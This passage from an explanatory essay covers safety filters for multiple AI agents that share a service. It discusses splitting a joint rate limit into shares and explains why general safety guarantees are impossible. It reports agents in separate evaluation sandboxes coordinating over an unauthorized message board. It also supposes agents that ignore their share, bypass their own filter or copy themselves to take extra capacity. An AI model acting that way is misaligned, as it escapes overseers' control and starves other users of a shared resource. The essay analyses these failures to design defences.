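u₁ + u₂ + … + u₁₀ ≤ 100 + γh

With γ = 0.1 per second, the agents may together send 150 requests per second when the backlog is empty and 100 when it is full. Complementary shares divide this limit as they divide braking between two robots. Under equal shares, each agent's filter enforces

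uᵢ ≤ (100 + γh)/10

and the ten conditions add up to the joint one. Each agent may start at 15 requests per second. After ten seconds at the full rate, room for 184 requests remains and the limit has fallen to 11.8. It approaches 10 as the backlog fills. An agent without access to the backlog can simply stay at 10, which is safe at any backlog the service can hold. Sending nothing also always satisfies the condition, so the filter cannot become infeasible through this limit alone.

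Equal shares waste capacity when some agents are idle. If seven of ten agents are idle, the other three may still send only 15 requests each at the start, although the service could handle 20 from each. Sah and Keshavan prove for robots that a condition involving any number of agents can be divided into shares, and that these shares may change at every moment as long as they add up to one. A coordinator could therefore lend the idle agents' shares to the busy ones. It would have to lower the idle agents' shares before raising the others, or the total could briefly exceed one.

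Joint limits are harder to divide among agents when several apply at once. Sah and Keshavan show that a set of commands can satisfy all the limits even when no division of those limits into shares lets every agent find a command that meets its own shares. To avoid this problem, agents must coordinate their commands as well as their shares.

### Defectors and copies

If one agent ignores its share and keeps sending 20 requests per second, the backlog overflows after about 19 seconds, even though the other nine stay within their shares. The nine could make room for it by dividing only 80 requests per second among themselves, or 8.9 each, when the backlog is full. If five agents each sent 20 requests per second, they would leave no capacity for the other five.

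Even this reserve assumes that a defector cannot send more than 20 requests. A robot's motors limit its acceleration, but a limit on requests depends on the program that enforces it, so an agent that bypasses its own filter could use the whole capacity alone. The service itself therefore has to count requests and refuse the excess. This means the resource's owner runs the filter, as in the Robotarium.

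The service also needs a way to identify copies of the same agent. Suppose one of the ten agents makes ten copies of itself, bringing the total to 20. If every copy receives a tenth of the limit, the shares add up to twice the limit and the service can crash. If the service divides the limit by 20, it stays safe, but the original agent and its copies get 55% of the capacity. Each of the nine honest agents drops from 10 requests per second to 5 when the backlog is full. A pair of robots needs no protection against this, because a robot cannot duplicate itself during an encounter.

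One remedy is to make copies divide their parent's share. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) proposes a way to address *constraint drift*, in which a safety constraint loses its force as a task passes between agents, memory and tools. It represents the constraint as signed data that agents inherit with a delegated task. The system checks the constraint before critical actions and records it for audit. Applied to shares, this would stop a copy from claiming a fresh one, but an owner could still register several agents under unrelated names.

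In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues propose placing agents in *sandbox economies*, controlled environments with market rules, audits, reputation records and oversight. A sandbox could provide the single authority that open networks lack. But reputation records depend on stable identities, because an agent with a bad record could otherwise return under a new name. The paper distinguishes sandboxes by how permeable their boundaries are, and suggests that high-risk sectors may require testing in an impermeable sandbox first.

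The assumption that sandboxes are impermeable can fail. In July 2026, agents in cybersecurity evaluations at the AI developer OpenAI coordinated on a shared, unsanctioned message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt's summary under the same title (2026) puts the number at about 1,200, all in separate sandboxes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also states that the models communicated through unauthorized channels. The incident did not test barrier filters, but it shows that agents in separate sandboxes may not act separately.

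This matters most for limits that rely on chance. In the service example, an operator might keep the individual limits of 20 because each agent is busy only 5% of the time. If the agents are independent, more than five are busy at once, overloading the service, only about 0.0003% of the time. If they communicate and become busy together, the service receives 200 requests per second 5% of the time. Dividing the joint limit among the agents does not rely on independence, so it keeps the service safe in both cases, provided every agent obeys its share.

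### Is a general guarantee possible?

Pandya and colleagues expect safety filters from control theory to extend to any AI agent if training captures the consequences of its actions. Baheri and Wei's narrower claim covers agents with a fixed list of tools and a few well-chosen facts. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that no general guarantee is possible once an agent can run programs.

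Their main proof uses a simple agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm therefore requires predicting whether the harmless program will finish. This is the *halting problem*, which no algorithm can solve for every program. They also prove that no guardrail can block every program that behaves like a given dangerous one while letting all others through. A list of approved tools does not help if it includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, because the interpreter can receive the dangerous program as data and run it.

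The problem becomes solvable in principle when agents have limited memory and time, as real agents do. But Franco and Gershenson prove that it is PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. A tester who can only run the agent may have to check every possible context, and a memory of ten entries with 100 possible values each allows about 10²⁰ contexts.

The proofs rule out exact filters, but not filters that block more than they need to, as barrier filters do. The practical value of such a filter depends on how much useful work agents can still do. In the file-system test, Baheri and Wei's filter blocked 4.2% of the possible combinations of state and call, and the scripted agent completed 99% of its tasks.

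None of the six tools in that test could run arbitrary code. If a seventh tool ran any program the agent wrote, a filter that records only the type of call could not distinguish harmless programs from harmful ones. The filter would have to forbid the tool or confine each program so that it could not reach anything valuable, in which case the guarantee would depend on the confinement.

When safety can't be proved, Franco and Gershenson discuss weaker definitions of it. One limits the chance that an agent's next request is dangerous, given that none has been so far. If this chance is at most 1 in 100,000, and ten agents each make 1,000 requests, the chance that any of the requests is dangerous is at most 10%. But they also state that agents that are provably safe on their own can be unsafe as a group. In the overloaded service, no single request is dangerous, so a limit on dangerous requests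 would not prevent the crash.
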